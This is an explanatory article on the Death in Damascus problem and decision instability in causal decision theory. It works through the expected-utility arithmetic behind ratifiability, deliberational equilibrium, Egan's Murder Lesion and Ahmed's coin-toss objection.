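# Death in Damascus and decision instability in causal decision theory

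## Why does causal decision theory's advice keep changing in Death in Damascus?

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published it in 1978, in a chapter that was one of the first full statements of causal decision theory (CDT). CDT says that one should choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, which is roughly the act one expects to bring about the best results. Its advice is fixed in most decisions, but in Death in Damascus it depends on what the agent expects himself to do, so it changes as he begins to follow it. Philosophers still disagree about whether the theory or the agent's situation is at fault.

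### The story and the appointment book

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers, and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see him there because their appointment was in Aleppo. The tale is much older than its use in philosophy. Somerset Maugham used it in his play *Sheppey*, and John O'Hara used Maugham's version as the epigraph to his novel *Appointment in Samarra* (1934). Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) mentions versions from the ninth century.

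To make a decision problem out of it, Gibbard and Harper added an appointment book. The book names a city and a time, and the man dies if and only if it correctly names the city where he will be. Its entries are weeks old and rest on highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this. He would therefore take his being in Aleppo tomorrow as strong evidence that the book names Aleppo, and his being in Damascus as strong evidence that it names Damascus. But nothing he does tonight can alter the entry. (Readers should look for the passage in the published chapter. According to a web page that reproduces it, *Death in Damascus*, the free draft lacks it; Gibbard and Harper (1976) had issued the working paper under the chapter's title, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*.)

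With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the man faces these outcomes:

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

### Two ways to value an act

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. CDT and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), both value an act by averaging the value of its outcomes across the possible states of the world, weighted by credence. They disagree about which credences to use.

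For CDT, the states K are ones that the act cannot affect, such as the contents of the book, and the weight on each is simply the agent's current credence in it:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Here u(A, K) is the value of doing A in state K, and the sum is over all states. This form of the theory comes from Brian Skyrms and David Lewis. Gibbard and Harper instead used credences in conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, then S would happen". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats the versions as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold.

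EDT is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

The weight P(K | A) is the agent's credence in K given that he does A. Gibbard and Harper described V as measuring how welcome the news of an act would be, and U as measuring how well the act would serve the agent's goals.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, is the standard case for telling the theories apart. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, then by EDT's formula taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so EDT favours taking one. By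 CDT's formula, if q is the agent's credence that the million is there, taking one box is worth q million dollars and taking both is worth q million dollars plus $1,000.

That $1,000 gap is the same for every q. Taking one box is a dominated act, meaning it does worse than an alternative in every state of the world. As Armendt points out, an agent who grows confident of taking both boxes will also grow confident that the opaque box is empty, but this gives no reason to switch. CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem therefore stays the same even as the agent's credences about their own choice change. In Death in Damascus neither act dominates, and the same change in credence is enough to reverse the advice.

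### Deriving the flip

Let r be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever city the man ends up in, and let p be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. The book can name Aleppo in two ways. Either he goes there and the prediction was right, or he stays in Damascus and the prediction was wrong. So:

P(book names Aleppo) = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

Staying saves him exactly when the book names Aleppo, so this expression is also the value of staying, U(stay). Fleeing saves him in the remaining cases, so U(flee) = 1 − U(stay).

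Suppose Death's prediction is 90% reliable (r = 0.9) and the man is fairly sure he will flee to Aleppo (p = 0.8). Staying is worth 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and fleeing is worth 0.26, so CDT recommends staying. Suppose this persuades him, and his credence that he will flee drops to 0.2. Now staying is worth 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 and fleeing is worth 0.74, so CDT recommends fleeing. If that persuades him too, he is again fairly sure he will flee, and CDT again recommends staying.

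The general pattern is easier to see from the difference between the two values:

U(stay) − U(flee) = (2r − 1)(2p − 1)

The first factor is positive for any predictor who does better than chance, so the sign depends only on whether p is above or below one half. The man should always choose whichever act he currently thinks he is less likely to perform. A weaker predictor makes the difference in value between the two acts smaller but doesn't remove the reversal. With r = 0.6, for example, staying is worth 0.56 and fleeing 0.44 when p is 0.8, and the figures swap when p falls to 0.2. This pattern, in which growing confidence that one will perform an act makes another act look better, is called decision instability.

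CDT's two recommendations don't contradict each other, because they depend on different beliefs. At any given moment, the formula recommends one act or, at p = 1/2, ranks the two equally. Some defenders of the theory regard this tie as the proper end of deliberation. Armendt separates the claim that CDT recommends an act, given certain beliefs, from the further claim that it recommends acting at that moment, which needs a separate principle.

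One might also object to p itself. Isaac Levi held that a person who is still deliberating has no credences about what he will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with James Joyce's reply that such credences are legitimate even though CDT does not need them. If Levi is right, the man has some credence about which city the book names, and CDT recommends the less likely one. But the difficulty returns once he has decided and knows it, because his decision is evidence about the book. If he still has time to change his plans, he has reason to do so.

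EDT produces no such reversals. Given that he stays, the book names Aleppo with probability 1 − r, so V(stay) = 1 − r. Given that he flees, the book names Damascus with probability 1 − r, so V(flee) = 1 − r as well. At r = 0.9, each act is worth 0.1. Neither value depends on the man's credence p, because supposing that he performs the act replaces whatever he previously expected. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) describes the man, from EDT's point of view, as merely unfortunate, with two equally bad options and no paradox.

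### Ratifiability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper concluded in their 1978 chapter that no decision in the case is stable. Whichever city the man decides on, he has evidence that he would be better off in the other. Later writers mostly describe this using Richard Jeffrey's concept of ratifiability, which he introduced to try to make EDT agree with CDT about Newcomb's problem. An act is ratifiable if it still has maximal expected utility on the supposition that one has decided on it.

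Harper gave the idea a causal form. Write U_A(B) for the causal expected utility of B, using the credences that the agent would have on the supposition that he chooses A. Then:

A is ratifiable if and only if U_A(A) ≥ U_A(B) for every alternative B

The test remains causal because the supposition changes the agent's beliefs about the book but not the book itself. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes passes the test. In Death in Damascus, if the man chooses Aleppo, his credence that the book names Aleppo becomes r, so going to Aleppo is worth 1 − r and staying in Damascus is worth r. When r = 0.9, these values are 0.1 and 0.9, so choosing Aleppo fails the test, and choosing Damascus fails by the same margin.

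Philosophers dispute what follows from the failure. Harper proposed that only ratifiable acts are candidates for rational choice, and that CDT makes no recommendation when there are none. Harper thought such cases pathological and fairly rare, because a coin toss that Death cannot predict would give the man a ratifiable option. Harper also thought the instability was not peculiar to CDT. If one treats Death as the opponent in a zero-sum game, the man has the same trouble as any player whose strategy the opponent can anticipate.

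Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, was not satisfied with a theory that gives no advice. He argued that an act in Death in Damascus can be rational without being ratifiable, because the alternative that looks better if one supposes one will choose that act is unratifiable too. This seems reasonable, since a test that both options fail gives the man no reason to prefer either, and he will still be in one city or the other tomorrow.

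### Unequal versions

In the symmetric case, EDT's advantage is slight, since a tie doesn't tell the man where to go. Unequal payoffs make the contrast sharper. Armendt credits the early version to Reed Richter, writing in 1984. In Harper's telling, escape is worth 0, death is worth −100, and staying in Damascus brings a bonus of 5 because the man can visit his mother. The bonus breaks EDT's tie in favour of staying. It leaves CDT unstable, because a man who is confident of staying still expects Death in Damascus and would give up the visit to survive. (Harper places the point of indifference at one half, as before. With a near-perfect predictor the payoffs actually put it at a credence of about 0.525 in staying.)

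Richter took cases like this to show that EDT is the better theory, and gave a further example with a partner instead of Death. Two people each choose option 1 or option 2, and each expects the other to make the same choice. If both choose option 1 they get 10 each, if their choices differ they get 100 each, and if both choose option 2 they lose 1,000 each. Richter thought one should plainly choose option 1 and avoid the disaster. But option 1 is not ratifiable, because an agent who is sure that the partner will choose it would get 100 instead of 10 by choosing option 2. Under CDT, the two options tie when the agent's credence in choosing option 1 is about 0.924.

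The example is a challenge to CDT, since a loss of 1,000 is a lot to risk for a gain of 90. It is less clear that the example shows EDT is right. Harper replied that a mixed act, which picks an option at random with set probabilities, has an expected value of 16.8 here if the partner mixes in the same way, more than the 10 from both choosing option 1.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses a version with simpler numbers. The man values his life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and Death is a perfect predictor. Suppose the man's credence that he will stay is 0.9. Then staying is worth $100, because there is a one in ten chance that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth $900 minus the $1 cost, or $899. For a general credence s in staying, the values are 1,000(1 − s) and 1,000s − 1, which are equal at s = 0.5005. EDT recommends staying because of the $1 cost, since it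 values staying at nothing and fleeing at minus $1. For CDT, the cost only moves the tipping point from 0.5 to 0.5005, and the advice is still to flee when s is above that point and to stay when s is below it.

A large enough cost does end the instability when the predictor is fallible. Let L be the value of the man's life and c the cost of fleeing. On the supposition that he stays, the book names Damascus with probability r, so staying is worth (1 − r)L and fleeing is worth rL − c. Staying is therefore ratifiable when:

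c ≥ (2r − 1)L

At r = 0.9 and L = $1,000, the threshold cost of fleeing is $800. Below that, a higher cost makes CDT favour staying over a wider range of credences. At $400, the man is indifferent when his credence in fleeing is 0.25, and he should stay if it is any higher. Above $800, CDT favours staying whatever he expects to do. Staying still does not dominate, because if the book names Damascus, a man who pays $900 to flee is $100 better off than one who stays. If fleeing cost only $1, Death's accuracy would have to fall to 50.05% before staying became ratifiable, so small incentives do almost nothing to stabilise the choice against a good predictor.

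The predictions can also be asymmetric, as Armendt suggests. Suppose again that fleeing has no drawback of its own, but that the book is right about 90% of the people who go to Aleppo and only 70% of those who stay in Damascus. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability p, the book names Aleppo with probability 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), which equals one half when p = 1/3. At that point he regards the two acts as equally good, even though he thinks he is twice as likely to stay as to go. EDT favours staying, because his chance of survival is 0.3 if he stays and 0.1 if he goes. Neither act is ratifiable, because the book is right more often than not about both groups.

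### Three complaints against CDT

Critics object to CDT's handling of such cases on at least three distinct grounds. One is that its advice does not settle. If a man consults CDT, expects to follow its advice, and then consults it again, he will get the opposite recommendation, so the theory seems to fail as a guide when he needs it. Whether this objection applies depends on the probabilities and payoffs. If Death's predictions are 90% accurate and the man's life is worth $1,000, the advice stops changing once fleeing costs more than $800.

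A man can foresee regretting his choice even when CDT's advice is stable. If fleeing costs $900 in that version, CDT recommends staying, whatever the man expects to do. If he stays, though, he is 90% confident that fleeing would have left him $100 better off. CDT favors staying only because of the remaining 10% chance, in which he would have died and lost the $900 by fleeing. Andy Egan, whom Armendt quotes, holds that it is irrational to choose the option that "you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". Both staying and fleeing break that rule, here and in the original problem. This makes the rule hard to use against CDT in particular, because a follower of EDT who picks either city in the original problem can expect the same regret. Arif Ahmed similarly objects that Egan's reasoning rules out every option in some problems. Causal decision theorists disagree about how much regret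 matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius counts it against the rationality of an act and Joyce does not.

The remaining complaint is that the man can foresee a bad result, but this also happens in Newcomb's problem, without either of the other troubles. An agent who takes both boxes expects to leave with $1,000 instead of a million, but CDT's advice doesn't change, and the agent has no reason to wish they had taken only one box, which would probably have left them with nothing. In the original Death in Damascus, the man survives with probability 1 − r in whichever city he chooses, and he would do no better by following EDT. His likely death counts against CDT only if some further option would improve his chances and CDT advises against it.

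## Does thinking the choice through to an equilibrium solve the problem?

The man in Damascus keeps getting new advice because each piece of advice changes what he expects to do. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that he should not act until this process ends. It ends in a deliberational equilibrium, where he has no further reason to revise his credences about what he will choose. The acts then have equal expected utility, and CDT permits either. Joyce was replying to several alleged counterexamples to CDT that Andy Egan published in 2007, which have the same structure as Death in Damascus but lopsided payoffs.

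### Egan's objection

In Murder Lesion, one of Egan's cases, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Joyce's version makes Alfred a despot and adds exact numbers. In the agent's population, 20% of people have a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. 80% of those with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of those without it shoot, and they always hit. Killing Alfred is worth 10 and refraining is worth 0. Shooting and missing is worth −30, because Alfred will then make life in the country much worse.

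An agent who knows only this should start with the following credences:

| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Refrains | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

Shooting does not cause the lesion, so CDT weights the outcomes by the overall chance of having it:

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

That is more than the 0 from refraining, so CDT seems to recommend shooting. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion (0.16/0.24), compared with about 5.3% of those who refrain (0.04/0.76). An agent who decides to shoot should therefore expect to miss. Shooting breaks Egan's rule about confidently expected outcomes, and he thinks it is plainly irrational. He reports that most of the people he asked agreed.

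In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco reconstructs the reasoning behind this intuition. On this reasoning, Mary will know more once she has acted, so she should judge shooting by the causal beliefs she would have after learning that she shoots. In Joyce's version, that makes shooting worth (2/3) × (−30) + (1/3) × 10, or about −16.7.

But EDT gives the same figure, and Fusco proves that the two must match. If Mary does shoot, the conditional "if she were to shoot, she would hit" is true exactly when she hits. Her credence in the conditional, given that she shoots, is therefore her credence that she hits, given that she shoots. Egan agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem, so he needs a theory that recommends taking both boxes there and not shooting here. Valuing acts in this way can't supply one. Fusco does not think the proof vindicates CDT, since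 it leaves unanswered Egan's reason for consulting one's better-informed future beliefs.

### Joyce's reply

Joyce denies that CDT tells the agent to shoot based on their initial credences. He distinguishes two principles. Current Evaluation requires an agent to value acts using their current credences. Full Information allows the agent to act on those values only if their credences reflect all the free evidence about what the acts are likely to cause.

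Suppose a blackjack player has seen one of her two cards, a seven, and can look at the other without penalty. She knows she should stand on 17 or more and take another card otherwise. Without looking, she puts her chance of having at least 17 at 0.4, which favours taking a card. Her calculation is correct, but it would be silly to act on it before looking at the second card.

In Murder Lesion, the evidence the agent has yet to consider is their own preference. Once an agent who follows CDT and feels free to choose works out that shooting is worth 2, they should become more than 24% confident that they will shoot. Shooters are more likely to have the lesion, so the agent should also become more than 20% confident that they have it. They used the 20% figure to calculate the value of 2, so they now have to recalculate.

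Egan's supporters could stipulate that the agent's preference is not evidence about the lesion. Joyce imagines a device in the brain that has a 20% chance of switching the lesion on at the moment of choice, whatever the agent prefers. CDT then does recommend shooting, but Joyce thinks this is right, because the agent faces an ordinary gamble with a 20% chance of losing 30 and an 80% chance of winning 10.

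If the agent's preference is evidence about whether they have the lesion, CDT can't single out either act. Shooting is worth 10 − 40 × P(lesion). Unless this is zero, the agent prefers one act, and noticing that preference gives them new evidence about the lesion, so they have not yet met Full Information. They have nothing more to learn only when P(lesion) is 0.25, where they are indifferent between the two acts.

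### Deliberation step by step

Brian Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation shows how an agent might get there. The agent values each act using current credences, then raises the credence of acts that are better than the current average and lowers the credence of those that are worse. Skyrms calls this seeking the good. One rule that does it is:

new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / average U

The average weights each act's value by the agent's credence in performing it, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0. In Murder Lesion, this scale adds 30 to every value, so shooting starts at 32 and refraining at 30. The average is 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48, and the new credence in shooting is 0.24 × 32 / 30.48, or about 0.252.

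Continuing requires a way to update the credence in the lesion, and a simple assumption is that the lesion's probability stays fixed at 2/3 given shooting and 0.053 given not shooting. The credence in the lesion then rises from 0.2 to about 0.207, and the value of shooting falls from 2 to about 1.7 on the original scale. Shooting is still better, so the agent's credence in shooting rises again, to about 0.263. It reaches about 0.308 after ten steps and levels off at about 0.32, where the credence in the lesion is 0.25 and the acts tie. The payoffs alone determine the 0.25, but the 0.32 depends on the simplifying assumption.

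The same rule quickly reaches an equilibrium in the original Death in Damascus. If predictions are 90% accurate and the man starts out 80% confident that he will flee, his credence falls to about 0.58, then 0.52, then 0.50. He never swings to being confident that he will stay, because he doesn't assume he will follow each recommendation. Armendt notes that rules which adjust credences continuously converge in this case without swings. Rules that work in separate steps can overshoot, but they also converge if the adjustments shrink over time.

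*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines Simon Huttegger's proposal to use Skyrms's model of deliberation to reconcile CDT with EDT. Deliberation in Newcomb's problem leads to the same conclusion however one fills in the details. In Death in Damascus the conclusion depends on those details, and the reconciliation needs more questionable assumptions.

Joyce concludes that at equilibrium the agent may shoot, refrain, or toss a coin, however weighted, because all of these have the same causal expected utility. Many people still feel that shooting is wrong, which he suspects is a bias towards leaving things as they are. He asks them to suppose that Alfred is on his way to murder ten people, and that a missed shot will lead to those deaths and a harsh regime. The payoffs become 0 for a hit, −10 for refraining and −40 for a miss. Each is 10 lower than before, so the choice is the same,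 but some people are now less comfortable with refraining.

### Does foreseen regret count against an act?

Neither act is ratifiable, even at equilibrium. With the fixed probabilities used above, an agent who decides to shoot will value shooting at −16.7 and wish to refrain, while one who decides to refrain will value shooting at about 7.9 and wish to shoot. The agent can foresee the regret in both cases, and it seems odd to choose something one knows one will regret.

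Joyce's answer is that U already counts them. Before the decision, the value of shooting is an average of its values after each possible decision, weighted by how likely that decision is:

0.32 × (−16.7) + 0.68 × 7.9 ≈ 0

Penalizing the act of shooting a second time because it is unratifiable would count the same consideration twice. Foreseen regret can still be a reason not to do something. If an expert warns a diner that they will regret eating a very hot pepper, the diner should expect to suffer and leave it alone. But the warning matters because it lowers the value the diner now expects from eating the pepper. In Murder Lesion, the acts still tie after the agent has taken the possible regrets into account.

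Joyce also asks how likely each regret is to be warranted. At equilibrium, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that shooting would be a mistake with a loss of 30, and a 75% chance that refraining would be a mistake with a loss of 10, so both expected losses are 7.5. Egan's supporters can object to the 25%, since an agent who shoots will revise it to 67% on better evidence. Joyce replies that the agent can't have that evidence until the decision is irrevocable. If the agent can still revoke the decision, they will change their mind and return to the equilibrium.

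Frank Arntzenius, whose 2008 theory also builds on Skyrms, takes regret more seriously. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Because CDT allows this, he finds it unsatisfactory as it stands and adds a requirement that the agent be in equilibrium at the end of deliberation. Joyce does not need this extra requirement, because he thinks Full Information already leads the agent to equilibrium.

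Joyce and Arntzenius also disagree about what happens once deliberation reaches equilibrium. Joyce lets the agent pick any of the tied acts. Arntzenius tentatively holds that making a mixed decision is just having certain credences about one's acts at the end of deliberation, such as being 32% confident of shooting, and not deciding to perform the acts with those probabilities. He therefore evaluates the agent's credences and not the acts themselves, which he admits is odd. The agent does not regret a mixed decision when making it, but Plommer (2015) points out in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that the regret may only be delayed. The agent eventually finds themselves performing one of the acts, and this is evidence that the other would have been better.

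Armendt thinks CDT needs no equilibrium requirement. He holds that its advice is right at each moment, given what the agent believes then. In his view, Egan mistakenly takes advice based on Mary's initial beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. The intuition that she should refrain comes from thinking one step ahead and stopping, when one more step would again favour shooting.

This matters most when deliberation uses up time or other resources. Full Information covers only freely available evidence, and an agent may run out of time before reaching equilibrium. Armendt would have the agent act on whatever credences they have by then. In the example above, an agent who starts at 0.24 and has to stop early should shoot, since shooting has the higher expected utility at every step before 0.32. An agent who starts at 0.5 and has to stop at once should refrain. The right act therefore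 depends on where an agent starts and when they are interrupted. Armendt accepts this, though it may seem arbitrary, because the two agents have different beliefs about the lesion. In practice he expects little disagreement with Joyce and Arntzenius, because anyone who sees that deliberation is heading for a tie can stop and pick either act.

### Paying to flee to certain death

Soares and Levinstein test Joyce's answer on the version in which Death never errs, the man's life is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. At equilibrium he is 50.05% confident that he will stay. They assume he then decides by flipping a mental coin weighted to match, because someone with accurate beliefs about himself will stay about as often as he expects to. He therefore pays $1 to flee nearly half the time, and they see no reason for him to do so when he is sure to die in Aleppo.

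Joyce doesn't require the coin, but this hardly helps, since his account permits the man to simply flee, even at much higher prices. If fleeing costs c dollars, the two acts have equal expected value when the man's credence in staying is (1,000 + c)/2,000. At a price of $999, this happens when he is 99.95% confident of staying, and each act is then worth 50 cents. Joyce's account still permits him to spend $999 on going to a city where he is certain to die.

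Joyce anticipated a similar complaint about Murder Lesion. Suppose that in equilibrium the agent thinks 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1% of those without it do. An agent who chose to shoot would then be about 99.7% confident of missing. Joyce still holds that shooting is permissible, because although shooters almost always miss, people who refrain almost always pass up a good chance to kill Alfred, and at equilibrium these considerations balance. He suspects that people resist this because they can't picture the agent as free to choose when the correlation is so strong.

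One can give the same reply about the $999 journey, since a man who stays could have saved his life by paying for it. The reply is consistent, but I find it hard to accept here.

 The 50 cents that each act is worth comes from a chance of survival that the man is certain he will not get.

### When no equilibrium exists

That gap also raises a doubt about the equilibrium. When fleeing costs $1, each act is worth $499.50 at the tie. In Skyrms's model, the value of being undecided is the average of the acts' values, so it is also $499.50. But the man is sure he will die and thinks there is about a 50% chance he will also lose $1, so he expects to end up with about −$0.50.

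Plommer argues that the averaging is a mistake whenever the predictor can foresee which act a mixed decision will lead to. He compares it to a bet on the species of one of two brothers from an animal shelter, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. Betting on either species is fair, but if a friend makes you bet "dog" when the other brother is a cat, and "cat" when he is a dog, you are sure to lose. Similarly, each city considered by itself seems to offer an even chance of survival, but a man who is undecided between them is sure to die if Death knows which one he will end up choosing. Arntzenius's mixed decision is then unratifiable as well. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which uses the equilibrium to settle what the agent should believe and doesn't need the mixture to be the best choice.

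Schwarz's 2021 blog post *Decision problems without equilibria* describes a harder version of the problem, in which neither a decision nor indecision is stable. Suppose that Death predicts straightforward decisions with 60% accuracy but always foresees how indecision will end. A man who simply decides on a city has a 40% chance of survival, and one who stays undecided has none, so he should not stay undecided. But if he decides on Aleppo, going to Damascus would give him a 60% chance, and if he decides on Damascus, going to Aleppo would.

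One could reply that equilibrium is only a state of the man's beliefs, with no separate process of resolving indecision for Death to foresee. Schwarz therefore adds Death's sister, who kills the man at once if he ends his deliberation unsure of what he will do, so that the uncertain belief is itself fatal. Full Information doesn't help, because the last steps of deliberation now put him in danger. Armendt's version lets him stop early, but if he is sure he will go to Aleppo, at that point CDT recommends staying in Damascus.

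Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should just choose a city, since the objection to each applies equally to the other, but he is not sure how to justify this. Perhaps every option is forbidden, decision theory gives no answer, what is rational is indeterminate, or some backup rule applies. Dmitri Gallow, commenting on the post, argues that the equilibrium remains. If indecision is listed as a third option that results in certain death, equal credences in the two cities are still an equilibrium. But being evenly torn between the cities seems to be the same as indecision, so the theory would both require and forbid it. Gallow concludes that defenders of equilibrium should not treat indecision as an option. Schwarz agrees but replies that a theory that recommends indecision must still take its bad consequences into account.

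Armendt notes that a stable equilibrium is not guaranteed when there are more than two options. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $20 in whichever of three boxes it expects the agent to take, $30 in the next box (the first follows the third), and nothing in the remaining one. No box is ratifiable, because the next one always holds $10 more. Equal credences are an equilibrium, since each box then has an expected value of about $16.67. But an agent who starts with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 does not approach this equilibrium under the rule above. After three steps the credences are about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.23, which are further from equal than at the start, and the agent now favours the second box instead of the first.

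In *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, Greg Lauro and Simon Huttegger (2020) identify a related problem, which is that the decision situation does not fully determine some qualitative features of rational deliberation. The three boxes are awkward for Joyce because Full Information requires the agent to keep deliberating, and deliberation leads away from the only state in which they could act. Arntzenius can say that a rational agent has equal credences from the start, but he then needs a reason for them other than that deliberation leads there.

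## Should you pay for an unpredictable coin toss or take a safe option?

Harper noted that the man would have a ratifiable act if he could let a fair coin decide where he goes. Harper assumes that Death can foresee the man's decision to toss the coin but not how it will land. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, this mixed act has an expected value of 1/2 wherever Death goes.

Suppose the man has decided to toss the coin, and this leaves him with a credence of 1/2 that the book names Aleppo. Staying, fleeing and tossing are then all worth 1/2, so no option beats the toss and it is ratifiable. Tossing a weighted coin would not be ratifiable. If the coin sent him to Damascus 60% of the time, he should expect Death to wait there, so the toss would be worth 0.4 and fleeing would be worth 1.

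The argument relies heavily on that credence of 1/2. Harper gets it by averaging what the man would believe after choosing each city, but acknowledges that beliefs after choosing a mixed act don't always match the average. For example, a man who thought Death waits in Aleppo for everyone who tosses a coin would want to stay in Damascus as soon as he decided to toss one.

Death might also penalize randomizing. Suppose Death kills one in ten of the coin-tossers who would otherwise have survived. Tossing is then worth 0.45, but going straight to either city is still worth 0.5 to a man who is sure he will toss. Any penalty, however small, therefore makes the toss unratifiable.

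### Ahmed's coin

A price works the same way as a penalty. In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed used this to construct a counterexample to CDT. A merchant offers the man a coin toss for a small fee, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land. In "On Dicing with Death" (2018), Lu sets out the proof that CDT never recommends accepting the offer.

Suppose that the man's life is worth $1,000, the toss costs $1 and travel is free. Let q be his credence that the book names Aleppo. Then:

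U(stay) = 1,000q

U(flee) = 1,000(1 − q)

U(coin) = 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499

The first two values add up to 1,000 whatever q is, so at least one of them is 500 or more. CDT therefore never ranks the coin first at any price above zero.

If Death is a perfect predictor of everything except the coin, people who buy the toss survive half the time and people who choose a city themselves never do. EDT values each city at $0 and the coin at $499, and it recommends the coin at any price below $500. If Death's predictions about people who choose for themselves are only 90% accurate, EDT values each city at $100 and recommends the coin at any price below $400.

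Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. Soares and Levinstein also count the case against CDT, which they think recognizes too few of the ways the world can depend on what an agent does.

CDT's refusal to pay looks less strange from the man's perspective when he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, compares a free toss with going to Aleppo. If Death is in Aleppo, the toss cuts the man's chance of dying from 1 to 1/2. If Death is in Damascus, the toss raises it from 0 to 1/2. Because the man considers the two cases equally likely, these changes cancel out, so even a risk-averse man should be indifferent to a free toss and has no reason to pay for one. But Plommer's objection still applies, since the man is sure to end up in the wrong city if he chooses for himself.

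### Which coins can Death predict?

Harper suggests that a man who has deliberated his way to an even tie has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he then chose on a whim, he would be as likely to go to one city as the other, and Harper assumes that Death can't predict this choice any better than a real coin toss. On that assumption, the man already has for free what the merchant is selling, and CDT is right not to pay. Soares and Levinstein instead call this mental coin pseudo-random, because they assume that the man can find no pattern in it but Death knows how it will land.

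Schwarz's 2017 blog post *Dicing with death* separates the possibilities. With life at $1,000 and the toss at $1, the average payoffs are:

| What Death can predict | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how a tie breaks | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| How a tie breaks only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

These figures assume that CDT leaves the man undecided between the cities until something breaks the tie. Under EDT, he buys the toss when Death can't predict it, and otherwise may pick either city. CDT does better than EDT when Death can't predict how a tie breaks, and worse only in the third row, which is Ahmed's case. The $0 for EDT in the second row is a little harsh. EDT permits him to decide firmly on Aleppo, which Death would foresee, but if he broke the tie on a whim, he would also survive half the time.

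On a closer look, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision in the third row. As in Schwarz's later examples of fatal indecision, a man who stays undecided between the cities is sure to die, and any inclination towards one city makes the other look better. The only other possible equilibrium is for him to be certain that he will buy the toss. But if he is certain of that, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would rather walk to Aleppo and save the dollar. CDT therefore has no equilibrium here.

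Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and tests the intuition in favour of the coin by imagining that the man must give up his arms for the toss. If he is sure that he will do so, he could instead walk straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. People may favour the toss only because they assume that some option must be rational and see that neither city is. Even so, Schwarz notes that deciding on the toss is the best of the unstable states, worth $499, while deciding on either city is worth nothing. A causal decision theorist who chose the best unstable state whenever a problem had no equilibrium would therefore buy the coin.

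Lu accepts Ahmed's arithmetic but doubts that the third row describes a possible situation. Death might extrapolate from the man's past behaviour, but the man has never met Death before, so there is no similar behaviour to use. Death might instead simulate the man's reasoning. Lu argues that Death would then learn only that the man reaches the tie, where he has no more reason to go to one city than the other.

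This shows that the man can't predict what he will do, but someone else might still be able to. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that anyone with a deterministic program's source code can predict what it will do. Death could likewise predict the man by using a copy of him that included whatever settles his choice when his options seem equally good.

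Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that nearly perfect prediction in Newcomb's problem is possible only by simulating a person's thoughts, and that the simulated person may be conscious and unable to tell that they aren't the real one. Neal thinks that CDT then recommends taking one box, since the agent may be the simulation whose choice determines what goes into that box. Likewise, if the man in Damascus might be Death's simulation, he can't assume that his decision has no effect on the book.

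Lu also argues that the man should keep his money even if Death can predict how ties break. Suppose a footballer faces a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by reading small movements before the kick. A gadget would randomize the direction of the kick but leave a scar on the player's hand. It is worth using, and CDT recommends it, because it deprives the goalkeeper of useful information. Now suppose the goalkeeper decides which way to dive as the player walks onto the pitch, keeps both eyes shut from then on, and still saves 99%. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar the player for no benefit, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper.

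The comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Ahmed. If the goalkeeper can't foresee what the gadget will do, players who use it still score half their penalties, while players who don't use it score one in a hundred.

### The envelope and the two boxes

The same inequality creates a problem for CDT when the alternative is a guaranteed sum. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, describes a case called the Frustrater, in which an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, all $100 is in the other. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, each box has $50. The causal values of the boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, even though agents who take a box usually find it empty.

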